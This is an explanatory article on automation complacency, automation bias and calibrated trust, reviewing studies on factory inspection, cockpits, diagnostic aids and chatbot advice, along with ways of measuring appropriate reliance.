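# Automation complacency and misplaced trust in workplace robots and AI: causes, consequences and remedies

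## What are automation complacency, automation bias and miscalibrated trust?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias, which is closely related, means relying on the machine's output instead of looking at the other available information. Psychologists first studied both in pilots and control-room operators. The same problems arise wherever someone supervises a machine that is usually right, which now includes factories, hospital wards, offices and call centres.

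For example, an inspector might work at the end of a line that makes metal brackets. A camera system photographs each bracket and lights a green or red lamp, but the inspector must still look at every bracket before signing for it. For weeks, every green-lit bracket turns out fine. The inspector also has a second line to watch, and starts glancing only at the lamp. Then dirt builds up on the lens, and hairline cracks stop showing in the photographs. The lamp lights green for cracked brackets, the inspector signs for them, and they leave the factory until a customer complains.

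The scene fits a working definition of complacency, in which a person monitors a machine, checks less often or less closely than some standard requires, and misses a failure or notices it late. Setting that standard means deciding how often a careful inspector would look, given how rarely the camera fails. Researchers disagree over whether a person who falls short of it is at fault at all.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an inspector passes a visibly cracked bracket because the machine's lamp is green. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when the lamp turns red and the inspector scraps a sound bracket that a quick check with a gauge would have cleared. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman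 and Dietrich Manzey, found that imperfect decision aids produce both kinds of error. It concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The missed crack is an example of both, since "complacency" describes how the inspector checked the bracket and "automation bias" describes the decision to pass it.

People can also trust automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would help, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is. If one bracket in 1,000 has a crack, a camera that wrongly flags one sound bracket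 in 100 will raise about ten false alarms for every cracked bracket.

*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. The inspector's remaining task, watching a lamp, may be one that nobody planned. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so a missed crack may stem from a decision made long before the inspector's shift.

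### Trust, reliance and errors

Trust is what the inspector thinks of the camera, reliance is how the inspector uses its results, and the outcome is how many cracked brackets get past inspection. Each can change without the others, so saying that the inspector trusted the camera too much confuses three different things.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to it. Operators who trust a system and intend to use it may not have time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.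 People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A trust questionnaire is therefore some guide to what workers will do, but a poor substitute for observing them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging AI support by people's actual performance and their recovery from the AI's errors, as well as by their confidence and trust.

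Lee and See's most influential idea is calibration, the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can actually do. Overtrust, which is more trust than the machine's capability warrants, can lead to misuse. In one of their examples, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. When people trust a machine less than its capability warrants, their distrust can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

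They added two refinements. *Resolution* is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If dirt on the lens cuts the camera's detection rate from 99% to 70% and the inspector's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which a person trusts each function of a machine separately. A camera may be excellent at detecting scratches but weak at detecting hairline cracks, so an inspector who trusts it equally for both will trust it too much or too little for at least one.

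### Robots, decision aids and AI assistants

Reliance differs between kinds of machine. A collaborative robot, or cobot, shares a workspace with people and has no fence around it during the task. Workers rely on it when they stand within its reach, hand it parts, or look away while it moves, and a failure can injure someone. Automated vehicles that share a floor with workers raise similar problems.

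A decision aid raises alerts or gives recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. Examples include the bracket camera and software that marks suspicious patches on a medical scan. The person's reliance on the aid shows in whether they accept, check or override its output.

Generative AI assistants produce text, code or answers on request, and AI agents also carry out steps themselves, such as editing files. Most experiments on reliance have used a simpler setting, in which an AI gives one label and a person accepts or rejects it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why this setting fits assistants and agents badly. Their output may be partly right. Their influence builds up over many exchanges and affects how a person frames a problem as well as the final answer. Some requests, such as those for career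 advice, have no agreed correct answer to compare with.

### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the machine's. Companies can easily collect it from their own records, but it is misleading.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 90 of 100 cases. Ana accepts every answer. Ben overrides 8 of the 10 errors but also 5 correct answers. Carla overrides the same 8 errors and 20 correct answers. Because an override always switches to the only other answer, it either corrects an error or creates one. The final score is therefore 90, plus the number of errors overridden, minus the number of correct answers overridden.

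| Worker | Errors overridden (of 10) | Correct answers overridden (of 90) | Agreement with the AI | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 87% | 93 |
| Carla | 8 | 20 | 72% | 78 |

Ben did well, but his agreement rate of 87% does not show it. A colleague who overrode 13 correct answers and no errors would have the same rate and a score of 77, while one who corrected all ten errors and overrode three correct answers would score 97. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often treat reliance and decision quality as the same thing.

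The example also shows the limit of calibrated trust. A worker who knows that the AI is right nine times in ten, and so overrides ten answers at random, can expect to change nine right answers to wrong ones and correct one mistake. That gives a score of 82, which is lower than Ana gets without thinking. Overriding helps only when the worker has some way of telling which answers are wrong.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the AI's ten errors are cracked brackets that it passed, and each mistaken override scraps a sound one. Carla lets 2 cracked brackets through and scraps 20 sound ones, while Ana lets 10 cracked ones through and scraps none. If a missed crack costs more than two and a half times as much as a scrapped bracket, Carla's mistakes cost less in total than Ana's, even though her accuracy is lower.

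People who agree with an AI may not be relying on it, since they might have given the same answer alone. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, then ask again. This lets them calculate a switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements. The fraction does not show whether it was wise to switch.

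*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two newer measures that address this by separating the disagreements according to who was right. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, counting only those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their own answer, counting only those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. The ideal score on both is 1.

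Studies still define over-reliance differently enough to change their results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used the older approach, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, and ten used the pair of measures just described. If a person makes a mistake alone, sees the AI make the same mistake and keeps the answer, the older approach records over-reliance, while the newer one excludes the case because the advice changed nothing. The findings may also be hard to apply in practice, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices and 20 had people answer before they saw the advice, whereas the bracket inspector sees the lamp first.

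Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice is an easy safeguard against mistaking an overall gain for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

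Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, quantifies that distinction. It separates *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong advice from right, from the *criterion*, a general readiness to accept or reject. Sensitivity, written d′, is calculated from how often a person rejects wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Each rate is converted to a position on the normal curve, and d′ is the gap between the two positions. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell wrong advice from right. Ben's d′ is about 2.4 and Carla's is about 1.6, although they caught the same number of errors.

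*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they rejected 80% of wrong advice but also 66% of right advice. Those pooled rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4. Much of the apparently good checking was a habit of sticking with one's own answer, which led to many mistakes because the AI was right 77% of the time. This kind of under-reliance includes algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice even when it is good.

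The criterion can also move unnoticed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the case that ordinary measures of accuracy and agreement do not show whether an interface has changed how much evidence people demand before they decide. For staff who check AI-written work, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, draw a practical conclusion: a test that counts only the errors caught rewards blanket suspicion, so it should also count correct statements that the candidate wrongly changed. By the first count Ben and Carla tie. (The authors work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind, and their evidence so far comes from simulated candidates.)

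None of this is easy to apply to a programmer who spends an afternoon with an AI assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, whether people click through to sources, and whether they reach their goal, perhaps weeks later. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measure how much work the tool takes over. They record a person's steps, use a language model to estimate how many steps an average user would have needed without AI, and calculate the share saved. A job that takes 12 steps with the tool and would have taken 20 without it scores 0.4.

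They tested the score on 40 freelance developers, giving half of them one hour for a programming task and the other half four, reasoning that time pressure makes people rely on tools. The average score was 0.451 in the short sessions and 0.308 in the long ones, while self-reported mental load hardly differed. The older measure, the share of AI-written code that developers kept, was about three times as high under time pressure, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. That measure may have been too noisy for this sample rather than insensitive to the effect.

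A high score does not by itself mean over-reliance. Developers who offloaded more generally understood their finished code less well, but one group that used the assistant to learn about unfamiliar tasks offloaded a good deal and still understood its code well.

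## Why do people stop checking a machine that usually works?

Most people who stop checking a reliable machine have something else to do. The inspector in the bracket factory has a second line to watch, and checking green-lit brackets takes time away from it. The leading explanation of complacency is that such tasks compete for limited attention. Manual tasks visibly go wrong without attention, while the automated task seems to run well without it, so people shift their attention towards the manual tasks. If this is right, people should monitor a machine well when they have nothing else to do.

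### The three-task experiments

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In the main experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, software watched four gauges for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed.

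An earlier report on 24 participants by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the procedure in detail. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, the pointer on one gauge shifted away from its normal position. If the software detected the shift, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. If it did not, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the other two tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

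One group used software whose reliability never changed. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25%). The second group's software switched between those two levels every ten minutes. In both groups, the software therefore missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block.

Participants whose software varied detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose software was constant. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. These rates imply that about three of every 16 malfunctions went uncorrected in the constant group, and fewer than one of every 16 in the varying group.

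In the other experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or varied. People could evidently see the faults and knew what to do about them, but they missed faults when they also had to track a target and manage fuel.

To explain why constant reliability should do more harm than varying reliability, the researchers borrowed an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. People have less chance to settle on a view of software whose reliability keeps changing. This explanation is plausible and correctly predicted which group would do better, but detection scores are only indirect evidence of people's mindsets.

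The researchers were surprised that, within the constant group, people with the worse software detected failures no better than people with the better software, even though they had seven chances per block to learn that it made mistakes, compared with two for the others. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that people may stop watching a machine closely if it is predictable, even if it is not very good.

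### Rare failures and experienced operators

Most workplaces would soon stop using software that missed one malfunction in eight, so a machine that fails only once is a more realistic test. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) compared how well people detected a single failure early and late in a 30-minute session. Among people who monitored a complex display alongside other tasks, more caught the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who monitored only the complex display did equally well in both periods, as the attention account predicts.

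However, detection also worsened towards the end of a simple monitoring task, which competition between tasks does not obviously explain. This looks more like the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in performance that psychologists have long observed when people watch for rare events. Some researchers have attributed it to mindlessness, meaning that watchers withdraw effort from a dull job. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this idea in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* by measuring perceived workload and stress during two kinds of vigilance task. They concluded that watching takes effort and that people's capacity for it is limited, so an inspector who misses a crack late in the shift may have been trying hard all along.

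*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, with evidence from pilots and air traffic controllers, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. (A later section discusses practice that includes failures, which is a different matter.) In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and lowered their workload. But when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. An employer who looked only at average performance could easily overlook this worse detection when the aid fails.

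People seem to monitor automation better when it hands the task back to them from time to time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found this improvement whether the transfers followed a model set in advance or depended on how well the person was performing. The result fits both explanations so far, since a spell of manual control brings attention back to the neglected task and interrupts the machine's routine.

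### Looking without noticing

The detection scores alone cannot confirm the attention account. If people with constant software had moved attention from the gauges to the manual tasks, they might have been expected to do better at those tasks, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management. Glances at a gauge are brief, so a few more or fewer might not affect a tracking score averaged over ten minutes. That explanation is a guess about where people were looking, which eye trackers can measure.

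Avril, Valéry and Navarro recorded the eye movements of 96 people doing a similar set of three tasks. For the monitoring task, one kind of automation supplied information and another took action, and the researchers varied the reliability of each from 0% to 100%. People spent the least time looking at the monitoring task when the information was most reliable, as the theory predicts. But the reliability of the automated actions had no effect on how long people looked or how well they performed.

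Looking away does not fully explain why people monitor automation poorly, because the problem persisted when researchers moved the display. In the early experiments, the gauges were off to the side, away from the manual tasks. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, put them in the centre of the screen, and people with constant automation still monitored them poorly. Duley and colleagues (1997) found the same effect when they placed the automated display where people were already looking for the tracking task.

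People can therefore look at a gauge that shows a fault and not notice it because their mind is on the target. In the bracket factory, this means that neither the inspector's signature nor an eye tracker can prove that anyone properly examined a bracket. A better screen layout may still save time and effort, but it is unlikely to cure complacency by itself.

People also notice a failure more easily when a machine stops than when it keeps running and gets something wrong. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a perfect diagnostic aid for an industrial process, then either removed it without warning or had it give wrong advice. Removing the aid slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The green lamp over a cracked bracket is closer to wrong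 advice, and the next section explains why people may accept a wrong diagnosis even after checking it.

### Trust is a poor guide to monitoring

Too much trust in the machine is probably part of the reason people stop checking it, but the trust people report is only weakly linked to how badly they monitor. The three-task experiments also give some reason to doubt that trust is the full explanation. The researchers had warned everyone that the software was unreliable, and some participants had software that missed seven of every 16 malfunctions. These people are unlikely to have thought highly of it, yet they monitored it about as poorly as people whose software missed two.

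*Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from people doing a similar monitoring task and calculated how unpredictably each person's eyes moved between parts of the screen. People who trusted the automation's performance more moved their eyes more randomly. The study found no such relationship for trust in how the automation worked or in the purpose behind it. More random eye movements don't necessarily mean more missed failures, so this result doesn't show that people who trust automation more catch fewer of its failures.

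If a survey shows that staff distrust the camera, their manager should not assume they are checking its results, because they may be too busy.

### Can it be rational to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection to this research in 2000. A person with several displays cannot look at all of them at once, and should look less often at one that seldom needs attention. Rarely checking a reliable machine can therefore be the right strategy, even though it means missing the occasional failure. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They thought the real fault might be poor system design.

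Missed failures are not enough to prove complacency. A fault that the software missed stayed visible on the gauges for ten seconds. A person who looked at regular intervals and recognised every fault they saw would catch about 83% of the faults by looking every 12 seconds, and 33% by looking every 30 seconds. Those figures are very close to the scores of the two groups in 1993. Real people look less regularly and sometimes look without noticing, so this is only an illustration. But the whole difference between the groups could come from one looking two and a half times as often as the other, and we cannot tell from the scores which interval was right for someone who also had fuel to manage.

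There is good evidence that people adjust where they look according to what they expect to see. John Senders reported in 1983 that five people watching six dials looked more often at the dials that changed faster, and that the relationship was linear. *Visual sampling processes revisited* repeated the study with 86 people and modern eye-tracking equipment and got very similar results. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen, 2021) compared drivers in a simulator with a computer model that divided its attention between tasks according to their estimated value, including beliefs about risk. The model's predictions fitted both where the drivers looked and how far they strayed from their lane. These studies are not about supervising automation, but they make it likely that someone who neglects a reliable machine is following a habit that usually serves people well.

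The bracket inspector's choice can be put into numbers. Checking a bracket pays, on average, when

probability of an error × chance of catching it × loss if it gets through > cost of the check.

Suppose a cracked bracket that reaches a customer costs 2,000 euros, a check has a 0.9 chance of catching the crack, and the inspector's time for a check costs 2 euros. If one in 500 green-lit brackets is cracked, a check is worth 0.002 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 3.60 euros, so the inspector should check. But if the inspector believes the rate is one in 2,000, the check appears to be worth only 0.90 euros, and skipping it looks sensible. The break-even rate is about one in 900.

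So an inspector can reason correctly and still make the wrong choice because of a mistaken belief about the error rate. Experience corrects that belief slowly. If one green-lit bracket in 500 is cracked, a run of 500 still has a 37% chance of containing no cracked ones. After such a run, the inspector has good reason to trust the camera. An inspector who then stops checking will find no errors, whether or not the camera makes any. Spot-checking one bracket in 20 would turn up a crack only about once in every 11,000 brackets. It would reveal a sudden collapse in the camera's performance much sooner, but not a slide from very good to good.

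The value of a check also depends on how many cracks the inspector catches and how much the check delays other work. If the inspector checks carelessly and catches only half the cracks, the check is worth exactly the 2 euros it costs. If the second line is busy, a check may cost 5 euros in delays there, which is more than it saves even at the true error rate. The rational account similarly explains the experiments by saying that people looked at the gauges when these were their only task because looking took almost no time from other work. The attention account also predicts this, so the result doesn't favour either account.

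Comparing people's monitoring with the best possible strategy can help to decide whether they are complacent or have found the right balance. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled the best strategy for the flight simulation and applied the model to data that other researchers had already published. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the best strategy allowed, which counts against the idea that they had found the right balance. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson pointed out that this does not fit complacency either, since a person who is growing complacent should get worse.

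The 1992 results pose another problem for the rational account. If people look as often as the failure rate justifies, then those whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block should have watched the gauges most closely. They faced more failures than the varying group did on average and had just as much to gain from catching each one, yet they caught fewer. The instruction to focus on the other tasks does not explain the difference, because both groups received it, although it may help explain why detection was so low in the constant group. Some people in these experiments probably did monitor less than they should have, but few experiments have set the standard needed to measure how much less.

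### Is "complacency" just a label for blame?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to the concept of automation-induced complacency itself. They used it as their main example of a *folk model*, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure, that nobody can prove it wrong, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. They wanted researchers to study what people do and pay less attention to states of mind that can only be inferred.

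Older definitions are open to this criticism. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quoted in 1992, defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". An investigator who finds that a pilot missed a warning can infer self-satisfaction from the miss and then use that self-satisfaction to explain the miss.

Railway investigators use the word "complacency" broadly. Aerossurance describes an analysis by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" was a factor in 75% of them. In one near miss near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back from a work site along a line where trains were still running. Nothing had happened, so they did it again after lunch. They all agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. But they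 were not monitoring a machine, so the experiments with gauges do little to explain why they took the risk.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the criticism to the whole field of human factors, which studies how people work with machines. They argue that the field has always treated people as unreliable components, although systems often keep working only because people adapt when the design falls short. They recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that it is ironic to automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. They also cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the nose down. Vigilance was of little use to the pilots because they had not been told the software existed.

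The objection is stronger against accident reports than against the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that people would monitor varying automation better than constant automation, and the results could have proved them wrong. They measured which faults people detected and how quickly, under the same instructions, and later researchers also measured where people looked. These measures of behaviour are close to what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for. Even without the word "complacency", the finding remains that people with other work to do miss more failures of a machine that behaves consistently.

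Accepting the attention account does not mean blaming operators either, since designers and managers usually decide how many tasks a person has and whether the machine ever hands work back. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose work Aerossurance discusses, suggests that investigators ask how people perceived a risk and how much of it they were willing to tolerate. For the cracked brackets, investigators would ask what anyone had told the inspector about the camera's error rate, how many brackets came past each hour, and who had decided to add the second line.

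## Why do people accept wrong advice from decision aids and AI assistants?

People sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice because they never checked it. In some experiments, though, people followed wrong advice even after opening every reading that contradicted it. A good explanation of these mistakes, called commission errors, has to cover both cases.

### Effort, ability and responsibility

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives three standard explanations. One is that people avoid mental effort when they can. For example, scrapping a bracket flagged with a red light is easier than fetching a gauge to measure it. If this explanation is right, people should accept more wrong advice when checking it takes more work.

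Another explanation is that people notice evidence against the advice but defer to the machine because they believe it is more capable than they are. When a camera reports a crack that an inspector can't see, the inspector may conclude that the crack is too fine for the eye. This inference is often sound. Suppose the camera is right about 99% of brackets and the inspector about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the camera is right about 92% of the time. An inspector who always sides with the camera will do well overall but will never correct any of its mistakes.

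People may also accept wrong advice because they share responsibility with the machine. Members of a group often put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. An inspector who thinks of the camera as a colleague may check each bracket less carefully. If so, making people answerable for their decisions should make them more careful.

### False warnings in the cockpit

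In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots in a flight simulator a false engine-fire warning. Every pilot shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no sign of a fire. Afterwards, 67% of the pilots remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

The shutdowns alone are weak evidence of bias. Ignoring a real fire could be much worse than stopping a healthy engine, so a careful pilot might act on the warning even while doubting it. The false memories are harder to explain as caution, because a pilot who had knowingly acted on the warning alone should have remembered only the warning.

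Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error on a simulated flight task. Participants had a very reliable but imperfect aid, along with instruments that were always right. They missed 41% of the events the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time. People who did the same monitoring task without the aid performed better.

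The form of the advice may also matter. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version only identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both versions helped pilots when they were right, but left them worse off than having no aid when they were wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action. Pilots followed the wrong recommendations even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted them.

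### Following a wrong diagnosis after checking it

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether the degree of automation matters and recorded what people looked at before they accepted a wrong diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault set off the alarm, they had to diagnose it and order the right repair. They also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

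One group of 14 participants did all this manually. Three other groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For one group, the aid only gave the diagnosis. For another, it also listed the actions to take, and for the third, it carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, so the researchers could see which readings each person had opened.

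The participants spent a first session of four and a half hours learning the system and passed a test on it. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the experiment itself, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong.

Six of the 14 people who received only a diagnosis followed it when it was wrong (42.9%), as did seven of the 14 who also received a list of actions (50%) and five of the 14 whose aid carried out the actions (35.7%). Of the 14 people who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the three aids could easily have arisen by chance in groups this small, so the experiment does not confirm that a higher degree of automation leads to more commission errors.

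Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, according to the click records. The other seven had skipped part of the check.

The time people spent on each reading helps explain this. While the aid was right, people who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the readings contradicted the diagnosis, only the people who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggested that the others had looked at the readings without taking them in, much as people in the monitoring experiments looked at a gauge without noticing the fault.

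Their second experiment tested this idea with 88 engineering students, all using the most automated aid. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had checked and what those readings showed. Eleven people had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Among the 77 people who caught the error, only four had similar trouble remembering.

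The numbers are very small, but the mistaken memories resemble those of the pilots who recalled signs of a fire. In both cases, people remembered evidence that agreed with the machine but had never been on the display. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason. So at most one person here weighed the evidence and deferred to a machine he considered superior. Belief in the machine may still have affected people earlier, by making them pay less attention to what they opened.

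People did not follow the aid's wrong diagnosis more often after a longer run of correct ones. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. Having seen a failure mattered more. Nine of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

The first experiment also gives some support to the effort explanation. People opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but completed only 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to adjust the system and watch the result. On those hardest faults, people whose aid did everything for them checked less than the other groups, mostly because they skipped the adjustments. People therefore check less when checking takes more effort, although most of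 those who went wrong in this experiment had checked fully.

Participants still did better with the aid than without it. The aided group diagnosed almost 100% of the routine faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the manual group over the same period. Across all 19 faults, people with the aid made about 0.4 wrong diagnoses on average, mostly on the one fault the aid got wrong, while people without it made about 1.7.

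### Why "check the output" is an incomplete instruction

If an employer had told these students to check the output, the click records would have suggested that 11 of the 18 had done so. Telling people to check gets them to open the right information, which is all a click record shows. To catch the error, they must also work out what the reading should be if the diagnosis is right, take in the actual reading, and compare the two.

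A more precise instruction would name the evidence that could prove the machine wrong. For example, the inspector could measure the bracket and write down the reading before looking at the lamp. This would make it harder to remember a reading that the gauge never gave. Such required steps may or may not reduce errors at work, but the experiments explain why simply asking for more checks might not reduce them.

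### Confident answers from a chatbot

Unlike the life-support aid, a chatbot answers almost any question, explains its answer in fluent prose, and often gives the user no independent information to check it against. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people often respond with "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of their own reasoning.

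In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions from a test designed to provoke a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this kind, a bat and ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation.

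People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with a chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Overall, people with the chatbot were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

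The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the same wrong answers without help. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. People opened the chat on only about half of the questions. If having it available made no difference on the other questions, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where people consulted it, and correct advice raised it by about 46.

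By the same figures, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time still got about 51% of their answers right, slightly more than people without one. Deferring to it was reasonable for anyone who didn't know the researchers had rigged it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when the machine reasons better than the person. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone had stopped thinking.

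Two further experiments varied how much reason people had to think. In one, with 450 participants, half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the other half. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), which indicates that they were better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of about 1.2, compared with about 0.3) and not just more suspicious. This suggests that people could have caught many of the errors but had not made the effort. The experiment changed pay and feedback together, so it cannot separate their effects.

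Wrong advice still made people less accurate. The paid group got 64.2% right on a question that everyone answered without AI, but only 45.5% right when wrong advice was available. The unpaid group got 42.4% and 30.7%, respectively. Pay and feedback improved accuracy in both cases but did not close the gap between them.

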